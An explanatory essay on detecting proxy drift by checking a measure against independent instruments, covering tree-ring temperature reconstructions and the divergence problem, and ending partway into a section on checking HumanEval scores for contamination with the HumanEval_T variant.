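# Checking a proxy measure with independent instruments and held-out test variants

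## Proxies, drift and what makes a second instrument independent

A proxy measure, or proxy, is a quantity that people record in place of something they cannot measure directly, called the target. Nobody took thermometer readings in the summer of 1400, so climate scientists estimate that summer's warmth from the width of the rings that trees grew that year. Schools use exam marks to estimate what pupils have learned. Using a proxy is justified because it moved together with the target in some period or group where people could compare the two. Calibration means estimating that relation, for example to convert ring widths into degrees.

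The relation between a proxy and what it stands for may not last. Drought can begin to limit a tree's growth more than cold does, and a school can start teaching to the exam. Such a change, over time or from one measured system to the next, is proxy drift. It is hard to detect because the proxy still gives plausible numbers. Metrologists use "drift" more narrowly. In the JCGM's vocabulary of measurement terms, *instrumental drift* covers only changes in the instrument's own properties and excludes changes in any recognized outside influence. Outside influences matter at least as much for a proxy, so the wider sense is more useful here.

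The usual remedy is to measure the target a second way. The second instrument is independent if its errors have different causes from the proxy's errors. An instrument here can be an exam, a questionnaire or a panel of judges, as well as a physical device.

Tests of artificial intelligence have the same problem. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It produces text, including answers to questions and working code, by repeating this prediction. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run many models on the same benchmark and treat the scores as evidence of some ability, such as reasoning or programming. Contamination occurs when the text a model learned from includes a benchmark's items, their answers or their source material. A contaminated model can reproduce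 a stored answer, so its score may overstate its ability.

Evaluators have two common defenses. One is a held-out set, which contains test items that they keep from everyone who builds, trains or selects the system under test. The other is a held-out variant, a new version of an existing item that is meant to demand the same ability at the same difficulty. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others aimed at a similar ability.

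### A model with small numbers

Write T for the target, P for the proxy and Q for the second instrument, and suppose that both follow the target along a straight line:

P = a + bT + e

Q = c + dT + u

The offset a is the proxy's value when T is zero, the slope b is how much the proxy changes per unit of T, and e is everything else that affects the proxy. The letters c, d and u do the same jobs for Q. Calibration supplies working values of the constants, a₀, b₀, c₀ and d₀, and with these each reading converts into an estimate of the target: (P − a₀)/b₀ from the proxy and (Q − c₀)/d₀ from the second instrument. Call the difference between the two estimates D. If the proxy's offset has since moved by Δa and its slope by Δb, while the constants of Q have held, then

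D = (Δa + Δb·T + e)/b₀ − u/d₀

All three ways the proxy can go wrong appear in D. The target, T, drops out except where it multiplies the change in slope. This makes the comparison possible, because we can compute D without knowing T.

As an example with invented numbers, let P be a ring width in hundredths of a millimeter, with a₀ = 20 and b₀ = 5 per degree, and let Q be the resistance in ohms of an electrical thermometer, with c₀ = 100 and d₀ = 0.4.

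| What has happened | True T (°C) | P | Q | Estimate from P | Estimate from Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 95 | 106 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| a falls from 20 to 10 | 15 | 85 | 106 | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| b falls from 5 to 4 | 10 | 60 | 104 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| b falls from 5 to 4 | 20 | 100 | 108 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Insects damage the tree (e = −15) | 15 | 80 | 106 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| A sunlit wall warms tree and thermometer by 2° | 15 | 105 | 106.8 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

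A lower offset produces the same gap in every year, while a lower slope produces a gap that widens as the summers get warmer. A large e in a single year looks like scatter, but if e has the same sign year after year, its effect is indistinguishable from a change in a.

The last row is the dangerous case: the target is the temperature of the valley, but both instruments stand beside the same warm wall and give estimates two degrees too high, so D is zero. In the algebra, a shared error of k degrees adds b₀k to the proxy and d₀k to the second instrument. After conversion, each estimate is too high by k, and the subtraction removes the error from D. If the instruments share only part of the error, only that part cancels. For example, if the wall warmed the tree by three degrees and the thermometer by one, D would be 2, and the one degree they shared would not show up in it.

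D has two further limitations. First, it does not identify which instrument is faulty. If the ring widths were sound and the thermometer's offset had drifted up by 0.8 ohms, D would again be −2. Second, opposite changes in a and b can offset each other. If a rises by 15 and b falls by 1, the effects cancel exactly at 15 degrees, though D is +1 at 10 degrees and −1 at 20. Comparing the instruments over a range of conditions is therefore more useful than comparing them many times under one.

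### Two conditions, and why independence comes in degrees

The proxy P and the second instrument Q should correlate, because both follow the target T. Q still counts as independent of P if it meets two conditions. First, among cases with the same true value of T, a high error in P should not tend to accompany a high error in Q. Second, no pressure or leak that reaches P should also reach Q.

The condition on correlation does not cover the one on pressure and leaks, because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that is the same for everybody. Suppose a coaching course adds exactly ten points to every pupil's mark on two different exams. The correlation between the errors on the two exams stays the same, but both exams now overstate what the pupils know by ten points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises the same worry about physical measurement, where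 a shared bias can prevent separate inaccuracies from averaging out.

No two real instruments meet these conditions perfectly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated independence as a matter of degree, with reliability at one end of a scale and validity at the other. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Giving the same test twice in a row is at the reliability end. Correlating one half of a test with the other is slightly closer to validity, because the items differ.

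A reworded test item belongs near that same end, because it usually keeps the format, the grading rule, the topic and often the underlying puzzle. Asking experienced programmers to review code that a model has written for a new project changes nearly all of these. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that contamination adds 12 points to a model's score on an original benchmark. If the stored solutions still fit the reworded items well enough to keep two thirds of that advantage, the score on the reworded test rises by 8 points, and the gap between the two scores is only 4. With the same contamination, an unrelated method on the same scale would show the full gap of 12, because contamination doesn't raise its score.

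Campbell and Fiske argue for using different methods because every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the trait and the way the test measures it. These two influences can't be separated with a single method. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

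Published data often failed this test badly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's character and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty (1 is perfect agreement) but at .13 with courtesy on the association test, so the ratings mostly reflected the rating method. Results were similar for rats in an activity wheel. Their hunger and thirst scores correlated at .87, about as well as either score correlated with its own repeat, while hunger in the wheel and hunger in a different apparatus correlated at .48.

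Another of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows agreement rising as independence falls. Staff, teammates and the subjects themselves rated the same group of clinical psychologists. For talkativeness, the teammates' ratings correlated .43 with the self-ratings and .82 with the staff's ratings, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. That access may not explain the whole difference, because Campbell and Fiske also note that staff and teammates both saw the subjects from outside, and that averaging over three judges made both sets of ratings more reliable. Even so, choosing the pair of instruments with the highest agreement would have meant choosing the least independent pair.

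### Three sources of drift

A changed environment is the simplest source of drift. When a condition that held steady during calibration changes, the relation between the proxy and its target can change too, even if nobody is optimizing for the proxy. For example, tree-ring widths and wood densities at some northern sites stopped keeping pace with summer warmth in the later twentieth century. A second instrument is useful here if the changed condition does not affect it.

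Optimizing the proxy is another source, known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four types, each of which changes the model above differently.

Their regressional type needs no change in a or b. Selecting for a high P also selects for a high e. If skill and luck vary equally among a hundred candidates and both follow a bell curve, a winner who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in skill, and to lead by only 10 on a second test with fresh luck. This kind of gap appears even when everyone has behaved honestly, so it is not by itself evidence of cheating. In the extremal type, selection pushes into a region where the calibrated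 relation no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

The causal type arises when someone intervenes to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which probably weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. The more serious problem for anyone using one test to check the other is that the training raises both scores, and D does not include the gain they share. In the adversarial type, people manipulate the measure for their own ends. In the University of Bonn's interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza describes how the French colonial government of Hanoi paid residents for each rat tail they delivered. Soon tailless rats, presumably left alive to breed, were running about the city, and some residents set up rat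 farms. Counting live rats in the sewers, unlike recounting the tails, would have exposed the scheme.

Leakage of the test is different again, because it can happen without anyone wanting a higher score. Developers gather public web pages as training text, and some of those pages contain benchmark items. Reuse adds to the risk. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took material from earlier benchmarks or from human exams, and such material is more likely to be in the training text already. In the model, a leak adds to e only for the exposed systems and only on the exposed items.

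Held-out variants are useful because of that last feature. If a model has stored the answers to particular items, fresh items of the same kind and difficulty remove much of its advantage. HumanEval_T, a template-based variant of the coding benchmark HumanEval, is based on this reasoning. Such variants help much less against benchmark-specific tuning, in which developers optimize a model for a benchmark's style and task types without training on its items. The variants have the same style as the benchmark, so the model keeps most of the benefit of the tuning.

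### Thermometers without a true temperature

So far we have treated the model's calibration constants as if somebody had compared each instrument with T. For the climate scientist that is nearly true, since thermometer readings can stand in for T. But thermometers had to be checked too, and the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls the difficulty of doing this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" meaning "concerning laws"). We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects height to temperature, but to test that law we would already need to know the temperature.

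Makers marked every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal parts, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed at other temperatures. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, on Chang's book of the same name, give an example in which mercury read 50, alcohol 44 and water 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was most accurate by mixing known quantities of hot and cold water and comparing the thermometers with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. Mercury came closest, but his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. That assumption did not hold under rival theories of heat. The true temperature of such mixtures was above De Luc's figures according to John Dalton's theory and below them according to René-Just Haüy's.

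The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, got around this by comparing thermometers with one another. He required only that instruments of the same type agree among themselves, a property he called comparability. His reasoning assumed only that a real quantity has one value in a given situation. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled at quite different pressures stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Other gases could not automatically replace air, since a thermometer filled with a sulfur compound differed from the air thermometer by nearly three degrees at 320°C.

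In Campbell and Fiske's terms, most of Regnault's testing was a test of reliability, because it compared air thermometers with other air thermometers. Such a test can disqualify an instrument but can't show that it is correct, because if air expanded unevenly with temperature, every air thermometer would have the same fault and they would all still agree. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) makes the same point, that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. The test was also not guaranteed to single out one type of thermometer, since two types could each have passed while disagreeing with each other, or every type could have failed. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to measure the small amount of air in its connecting tubes, where an error would hardly matter.

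Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, argues that the choice of air was not a mere convention, because detailed experiments on reproducibility constrained it. Chang's own explanation is that concept and instrument improve each other by turns, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People with only a rough sense of hot and cold could build crude instruments, use them to sharpen the concept of temperature, and then use the sharper concept to build better instruments. No step required a measurement already known to be true. The account is persuasive for temperature, where the rounds of correction did converge. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being will converge in the same way, and the same doubt seems fair for benchmarks of "reasoning", a word that test-builders define in different ways.

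Agreement between instruments of different kinds is stronger evidence than Regnault's test could provide. In the decades before his work, chemists and physicists tried to judge the pottery-maker Josiah Wedgwood's thermometer, which measured the heat of very hot furnaces by the shrinkage of clay. They compared it with other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool and measuring the expansion of air. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers each of these standards as poorly founded as Wedgwood's own, and thinks their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement matters because errors in the assumed law of cooling and the assumed expansion of air have no evident reason to match.

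Agreement between two instruments is stronger evidence that neither has drifted when their causes of drift are unrelated. Suppose each instrument has a one in ten chance of having drifted. If the causes are unrelated, both have drifted in one case out of a hundred, and they agree in only some of those cases, because they must also have drifted in the same direction by a similar amount. If a single cause affects both equally, both have drifted in one case out of ten, and they agree every time. The readings may look the same in either situation, so judging what an agreement is worth requires knowing something about how each instrument works and what has been affecting it.

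## Tree rings checked against thermometers

Turning a core of wood into a temperature estimate takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can look like a change in the trees. Dendroclimatologists, who study past climate through tree rings, choose the trees, remove the effect of each tree's age, calibrate the result against thermometer readings and test it on readings they kept out of the calibration. Their best-known case of proxy drift is the divergence problem. From about 1960, wood density at many northern sites began to imply cooler summers than thermometers recorded. Researchers still disagree about how much of this divergence was a real change in the trees.

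### From wood to degrees

Cold usually limits tree growth near the upper or northern edge of a forest, so warm summers show in the rings. *Trees tell of past climates* (Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues, 1998) describes a network of such sites around the Northern Hemisphere and the two measurements researchers most often take there. The simpler one is ring width. The other is maximum latewood density, the density of the densest wood in a ring, which forms late in the growing season. To measure it for *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (2026), Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues cut samples into slices 1.2 millimeters thick, X-rayed them and recorded the brightness of the images at a resolution of 0.01 millimeters. Density usually follows a single summer more closely than width does, because trees store carbohydrates and a good year therefore also affects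 the width of the next ring.

Each tree's rings also reflect its soil, neighbors and genes. Researchers therefore assign every ring to a calendar year and average many trees into one series, called a chronology. Averaging cancels out much of the variation that the trees do not share, but it works better for year-to-year changes than for slow ones.

Slow changes are also hard to recover because width and density both decline as a tree gets older. If the trees in a sample were older on average in 1980 than in 1900, their raw average would fall even in a constant climate. The usual correction is detrending, which fits a smooth curve through each tree's measurements and keeps only the departures from the curve. But the curve cannot separate aging from climate. If warming has added exactly as much density to a tree as aging has taken away, the tree's measurements are level, so the fitted curve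 is level too and the detrended series contains no warming. Fitting a separate curve to each tree generally removes climate changes that last longer than the trees lived.

One alternative is regional curve standardization. Researchers line up all the trees by age instead of by date, average them into a single growth curve and compare each tree with that curve. The trees reached any given age in different decades or centuries, so climate partly averages out of the curve, and the comparison preserves more of the slow change in climate. The method needs many trees of different ages, and it can also be biased, for example if the oldest trees in a stand are old because they always grew slowly.

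Calibration then turns the chronology into degrees. Let P be the chronology's value in some year, P̄ and s_P its mean and standard deviation over the calibration years, T̄ and s_T the same for the thermometers, and r the correlation between the two. Two conversions are common:

Regression: estimate = T̄ + r(s_T/s_P)(P − P̄)

Scaling: estimate = T̄ + (s_T/s_P)(P − P̄)

Regression gives the smallest squared error in the calibration years, but its departures from the mean are only r times as large as those from scaling, where r is the correlation between the tree rings and the thermometer readings. If r is 0.7 and scaling estimates that a summer was two degrees warmer than average, regression estimates only 1.4 degrees. Esper, Frank and colleagues (2010) chose scaling in *Trends and uncertainties in Siberian indicators of 20th century warming* because most forms of regression suppress long-term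 variability.

### Two scores for the withheld years

A formula fitted to one set of years will look good on those years, so dendroclimatologists verify it on thermometer readings that they reserved. Write xᵢ for the measured temperature in a reserved year and x̂ᵢ for the estimate from tree rings. Let x̄c be the mean measured temperature over the calibration years and x̄v the mean over the verification years. The two standard scores are the reduction of error (RE) and the coefficient of efficiency (CE), with all sums running over the verification years:

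RE = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄c)²

CE = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄v)²

RE and CE both equal 1 for a perfect reconstruction and have no lower limit. RE is positive if the tree-ring reconstruction has a smaller squared error over the verification years than the calibration average used for every year. CE is positive only if the reconstruction has a smaller squared error than the average of the verification years themselves, which is a harder test because a forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance. RE's denominator is larger than CE's by n(x̄v − x̄c)², where n is the number of verification years, so CE can never be higher than RE.

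An invented example shows which errors each score detects. The calibration mean is 10°C, and the thermometers read 11, 12, 13 and 12°C in four reserved years.

| Reconstruction | Estimates (°C) | Correlation | RE | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right level, no year-to-year signal | 12, 12, 12, 12 | undefined | 0.89 | 0 |
| Right pattern, 1° too cold | 10, 11, 12, 11 | 1 | 0.78 | −1 |
| Right pattern, 2° too cold | 9, 10, 11, 10 | 1 | 0.11 | −7 |

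A constant offset does not affect a correlation. RE rewards a reconstruction heavily for showing that the reserved years were warmer, and it stays positive in the last row even though the reconstruction missed the whole two-degree rise. The offset lowers CE in both lower rows, and the first row earns no credit under CE because only its average is right.

The choice of reserved years matters as much as the score. Wilson, D'Arrigo and colleagues (2007), in *A matter of divergence*, calibrated a hemispheric reconstruction on 1850–1895 and 1943–1988 combined and verified it on 1896–1942. Mean temperatures in the calibration and verification years were −0.17 and −0.18°C relative to their baseline, so RE and CE were nearly equal. The reconstruction passed, but the test did not show whether it could follow temperature to a new mean level. The verification years also ended before the divergence began,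 so no score on them could have detected it. Wilson and colleagues checked for divergence separately by looking for leftover trends in the errors over the whole period.

### Alaska, then the hemisphere

Jacoby and D'Arrigo (1995), in *Tree ring width and density evidence of climatic and potential forest change*, measured ring width and density in the same trees in central and northern Alaska. The widths indicated that annual temperatures had risen over the past century, peaked in the 1940s and stayed near their highest level in three centuries. The densities indicated that summers were warm but no warmer than in some earlier periods. Estimated warming over the century was 2 to 3 degrees from the widths and 0.5 to 1 degree from the densities. Because width was used to estimate annual temperature and density to estimate summer temperature, this difference does not by itself show a fault in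 either measure. But Jacoby and D'Arrigo suggested that higher temperatures combined with drier years might be changing how the trees respond to climate.

Three years later Briffa's group reported the problem on a much larger scale. Their network had 314 sites at high latitude or high elevation, 83 of them in North America. They typically had 24 to 30 samples from 12 to 15 trees at each site. They detrended each series with a Hugershoff curve, which combines polynomial and exponential functions. They then averaged the sites into eight large regions and compared the results with April to September temperatures. All the density series ended in 1983.

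Averaged over the hemisphere, tree-ring density tracked short-term temperature changes well, with a correlation of about 0.7 over 1881–1981 after slow variations were filtered out. When the data were instead smoothed over decades, the correlation was 0.89 for 1881–1960 but only 0.64 for 1881–1981. In several regions the smoothed tree-ring series fell more than one standard deviation below the thermometer readings, and in some cases more than two, with the largest gap in Siberia.

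The tree rings still differed between warm and cool summers, but they didn't show the slow upward trend in temperature. Anyone who checked the proxy only by its year-to-year correlation would have found nothing wrong. The group described the cause as unknown in its *Nature* paper, *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998). It also noted that if northern forests respond less to warming than they do in models, they may take up less carbon, and estimates of future carbon dioxide could be too low.

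### Candidate causes

Drought is a plausible cause, because warmth makes trees lose more water and a dry tree cannot make use of a longer or hotter summer. At the Firth River in northeastern Alaska, ring width agreed well with summer temperature from 1901 to 1950 but had no significant relation to it from 1951 to 2001. Ring density from the same area has continued to track temperature more closely than ring width has. In the southern Rocky Mountains, Kunz and colleagues found that wider rings began to coincide with wetter conditions in the 1970s, as expected if water had begun to limit growth.

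Another proposal is a thermal threshold, a temperature above which extra warmth no longer helps, much as the wind gauge reads too low in very strong winds. Correlations between density and midsummer temperature dip at some Rocky Mountain sites, most clearly at Mount Belknap in Utah, and Kunz and colleagues suggest that midsummer there may be warm enough in almost every year. The 1998 network may have been more exposed to this than necessary, because at most of the northern locations the nearest Briffa sites were 221 to 822 meters lower than the new ones. That difference implies temperatures 1 to 5 degrees higher and growth less limited by cold.

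Air pollution reduced the sunlight reaching the ground in the later twentieth century. This dimming would affect trees, which need light as well as warmth, but not a shaded thermometer. Kunz and colleagues found that density follows daily maximum temperature better than daily mean temperature, and maximum temperature depends more on sunshine. They call the connection to dimming speculative. The advantage of maximum temperature was also larger in the first half of the century than later, whereas I would expect it to grow if light were becoming scarcer.

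Researchers have also suggested carbon dioxide, nitrogen pollution, ozone loss and stronger ultraviolet light as causes of the divergence. Wilson and colleagues point out that many of these changed together, so a correlation with any one of them proves little. Carbon dioxide also rose everywhere, while many temperature-sensitive sites show no divergence, which counts against it as an explanation. Wilson and colleagues built their reconstruction from 15 records from such sites. It followed recent warming better than earlier reconstructions had, though it was still slightly too cold after 1988. They included only records that agreed with local thermometers, so that agreement does not count as a test, but it does show that divergence is not universal.

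The remaining possible causes are the researchers' own choices of trees, curves and seasons. These are easier to test than the environmental causes, because researchers can change a single choice and recompute the gap.

### Nine new sites in the Rocky Mountains

Kunz and colleagues did this with new samples, collected in 2022 and 2023 from nine sites between 38 and 69 degrees north. The five northern sites had white spruce and the four southern sites had Engelmann spruce. At each site they sampled at least 50 living trees, deliberately including young ones, and obtained 93 to 113 density series. The new chronologies cover the four decades of fast warming that the 1998 data lacked.

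The researchers scaled each tree-ring chronology to the thermometer record for 1893–1950, then compared the two from 1951 to 2020. To calculate their main measure, the residual trend, they subtracted the measured temperature from the tree-ring estimate, smoothed the difference over ten years, fitted a straight line and multiplied its slope by the number of years. A residual trend of −1.49°C means the estimate fell behind the thermometers by about 0.02°C a year for 70 years. They also reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the smoothed differences.

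The divergence persisted with the 1998 method, and the offset exceeded 1°C by 2020. Two changes removed most of the divergence. The starting row below already uses daily maximum temperature, whereas the 1998 study used mean temperature.

| Detrending and target season | Residual trend, north (°C) | Residual trend, south (°C) | RMSE, north (°C) | RMSE, south (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugershoff curve, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
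| Signal-free spline, April–September | −0.90 | −0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Signal-free spline, best season for each site | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The spline in the second row is a smooth curve that becomes stiffer as the tree gets older. "Signal-free" means that the researchers estimate the variation the trees share and remove it before fitting the curve, so the curve absorbs less of the climate signal. Changing the curve removed about 40% of the original trend in the north and two thirds in the south. Changing the season removed another 38% in the north and 23% in the south. Making the changes in the opposite order might give different shares.

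The choice of trees had a fairly small effect. When Kunz and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the oldest trees, as in traditional fieldwork, the residual trend for 1984–2020 changed from −0.86 to −0.97 in the north and from −0.74 to −0.66 in the south. Using all the trees gave slightly higher correlations and smaller errors.

Kunz and colleagues restricted the new curve's upward slopes, on the assumption that a rise in density late in a tree's life reflects climate rather than aging. That is reasonable for trees whose density normally declines with age, but a rise from another cause, such as fertilization by carbon dioxide, would also be counted as warming. In the curve's favor, the closer fit to the warming did not come with recent swings that were unnaturally large compared with earlier ones.

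### Does choosing the season weaken the test?

Density correlated best with temperature from May to August at four sites, in July and August at three, and in August alone at the two southernmost. Kunz and colleagues chose these windows using data from 1894–2020, which includes all the years on which they then judged the divergence, so they held out no years for verification.

Their defense is that they first-differenced both series, replacing each year's value with its change from the year before. Differencing turns a steady trend of k degrees a year into a constant k, which has no effect on a correlation. The procedure therefore could not pick a season just because its warming trend happened to match the trend in the trees. It picked the months whose year-to-year changes the trees followed most closely, and the trends then matched better too. The better match in trends is real evidence because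 it did not have to follow from the match in yearly changes.

This check is still weaker than a blind test. Picking the best of many windows raises the year-to-year correlation to some extent by luck, so the improvement at Mount Belknap, from 0.40 to 0.64, is partly a product of the search. The trees' best season also seems to have moved. Correlations with spring and early summer temperatures have weakened since the 1960s even in the north, while those with July and August have held steady or increased. A search that includes recent decades will therefore favor the months whose correlations have held up. Someone choosing a season in 1950 might have picked a longer one, and would then have seen more divergence. A reconstruction of the year 1400 needs the season that mattered to trees at that time.

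A stricter test would use only the 1894–1950 data to choose the season and the curve, then compute the residual trend for 1951–2020 once, without changing either choice. Without that test, the Rocky Mountain result shows that a defensible set of choices reconciles the trees with the thermometers, but not that a researcher without access to the recent thermometer readings would have made those choices.

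### What remained in the south

Combining the five northern sites into one composite and comparing it with temperatures over the wider region left a residual trend of only −0.09°C and gave a correlation of 0.76 for May to August. The southern composite also lost its negative trend, but its year-to-year agreement with temperature weakened from the 1960s and was not statistically significant for part of the 1980s and 1990s. The weakening affected all months about equally, so a shift in season does not explain it.

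Drought probably explains the errors of the southern composite. Kunz and colleagues compared them with the Palmer Drought Severity Index, which estimates soil dryness. Density fell far below what the temperature would predict in the droughts around 1960, in the 1980s and in the 2000s, and the link between the errors and dryness became stronger over time. The Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s had less effect, which suggests that the trees have become more sensitive to drought.

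This is the reverse of the 1998 finding, in which the trend was lost but the year-to-year signal remained. A small residual trend in the south could even result from two offsetting changes. Kunz and colleagues suggest that wood density may have increased in general while its response to temperature weakened. Checking a proxy against its target therefore requires at least two comparisons, one of slow changes and one of fast ones.

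### Errors in the thermometers

When tree rings and thermometers disagree, the thermometer readings may be wrong. *Warmer early instrumental measurements versus colder reconstructed temperatures* (Frank, Büntgen and colleagues, 2007) examines a mismatch in the early part of the record. Thermometers showed warmer summers than tree rings did in the European Alps before about 1850 and across the Northern Hemisphere before about 1900.

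In the Alps, the gap appeared in four reconstructions, two based on ring width and two on density, which used different detrending methods and shared only a few percent of their wood. A fault in one method or one set of trees is therefore unlikely to explain it. Other evidence also supports the tree-ring reconstructions. Alpine glaciers reached about their greatest extent in the 1850s, which is hard to reconcile with warm summers in the preceding decades, and written records of summer snowfall also suggest cooler conditions.

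Frank and colleagues considered five explanations, including detrending and the carry-over of growth between years. For the Alps, they judged inconsistencies in the thermometer records to be the most important, and pointed to early shelters that may have let the thermometers get too warm. Böhm, Jones and colleagues, in *The early instrumental warm-bias*, date the change in shelters to 1850–1870, after which various types of screen came into use in the region. For the hemisphere, the choice of temperature record seemed to matter most, since the early gap appears when the trees are compared with summer temperatures but largely disappears with annual ones.

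Temperature measurements are uncertain in Siberia, where Briffa's group had found the largest divergence. Only 13 weather stations east of the Urals and north of 60°N had data in 1910. Esper and colleagues compared the stations in this area with 78 tree-ring sites and expressed each source of uncertainty in degrees Celsius. Climate scientists adjust station records to remove the effects of moved stations and changed instruments, and these adjustments altered ten-year averages for the period before 1940 by up to 1.3°C. The choice of detrending method made a difference of 0.6 to 0.8°C, and the choice of calibration years made a difference of up to about 0.4°C. Each of these effects is large enough to matter when the divergence is around 1°C.

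In their data from northeastern Siberia, the gap between tree-ring estimates and thermometer readings depends heavily on the period used to align the two series. With Hugershoff curves and a match over the years before 1941, the tree-ring estimates fall below the thermometer readings after 1950, which is the familiar divergence. With regional curve standardization and a match over 1941–1990, the recent gap disappears, but a gap of similar size appears before 1920, with the tree-ring estimates above the thermometer readings.

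Esper and colleagues conclude that the Siberian divergence could easily be a product of such choices, and they recommend calibrating over the full period of overlap. Their results make the 1998 finding much less secure. However, a calibration that uses every year leaves none for verification, and it will spread a real drift over the whole record, where it is harder to see. Frank and colleagues say that neither verification scores nor first principles can generally identify the right detrending method.

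### Centuries without thermometers

There are no thermometer readings from the year 1000, so researchers have to assume that trees responded to temperature then as they did during calibration. Divergence puts that assumption in doubt in two ways.

If the trees did stop responding once summers became two degrees warmer than average, a medieval summer three degrees warmer would have left the same ring as one two degrees warmer, and the reconstruction would be too cold. There is therefore a serious argument that if tree rings do not show the warmth of the late twentieth century, their failure to show equal warmth in the Middle Ages is poor evidence that it was absent.

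Briffa's group warned about the opposite error. Suppose density normally rises by 5 units per degree, but the calibration includes recent years in which it rose by only 4. A medieval ring 10 units above average should convert to 2 degrees of extra warmth, but the faulty calibration gives 2.5. They advised either correcting for the recent decline or calibrating on years without it. They acknowledged that leaving years out shortens the overlap with the thermometer record, which was already too short to verify slow changes well.

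A committee of the US National Research Council addressed the first argument in its 2006 report, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years*. It agreed that divergence lowers confidence in a constant relation between these proxies and temperature, but said that, on the evidence so far, the problem seemed confined to the twentieth century and to areas north of about 55 degrees. Northern and more southerly tree-ring records had moved broadly together in earlier centuries, including the medieval warm period, and had separated only recently. If warmth alone had caused the divergence, the two groups should have separated in the medieval warm period too.

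That reply uses the southern trees as a second instrument, so it holds only if they don't have the same fault. Few long records were available to check this, and before about 1600 the uncertainties were too large to tell whether tree rings agreed with other proxies. Kunz and colleagues' four southern sites all lie below 55 degrees, and drought has weakened the year-to-year signal there. The trend at those sites survived, so the committee's point still has some force, but it would be risky to assume that southern trees are unaffected.

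The divergence became a public controversy because of a graph that Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia, a co-author of the 1998 papers, prepared in 1999 for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization statement on the climate. The graph showed temperatures over the past thousand years. For Briffa's density series, Jones dropped the values after 1960, when they declined, and continued the curve with thermometer readings. Readers could not tell from the graph that he had done either. In 2009, an email in which Jones described what he had done became public along with others, and the university commissioned an independent review under Sir Muir Russell.

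In 2010 the review found the graph misleading. It said Jones should have made plain, ideally in the graph itself and at least in the caption or the text, that a reconstruction stopped early and that the curve combined proxy and thermometer data. It did not object to either step in principle. There was a scientific case for leaving out the late values, since Briffa's group believed that something other than temperature had lowered them. But comparison with thermometers in those decades had shown a large error in the proxy, and readers who cannot see the late values will trust the earlier centuries of the curve more than the evidence allows.

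## HumanEval checked against HumanEval_T

Programming skill can't be measured as directly as temperature, so for several years the usual proxy was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. The problems and their solutions later spread across the internet, so a high score may partly reflect contamination of the training data.

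Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, checked for leakage with HumanEval_T, whose problems are altered copies of HumanEval's. All four models they tested had lower average scores on HumanEval_T than on HumanEval. Leakage would produce that result, but so would harder problems, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### How HumanEval works

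Each problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. In the first problem, HumanEval/0, the function receives a list of numbers and a threshold and must report whether any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is "False".

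A program then grades the answer with unit tests, each of which runs the function on one input and compares the output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Earlier evaluations had often compared the text of a model's code with that of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected that method because very different programs can do the same thing. They found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more than correct programs did.

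A language model can give a different answer each time, so the score is a probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

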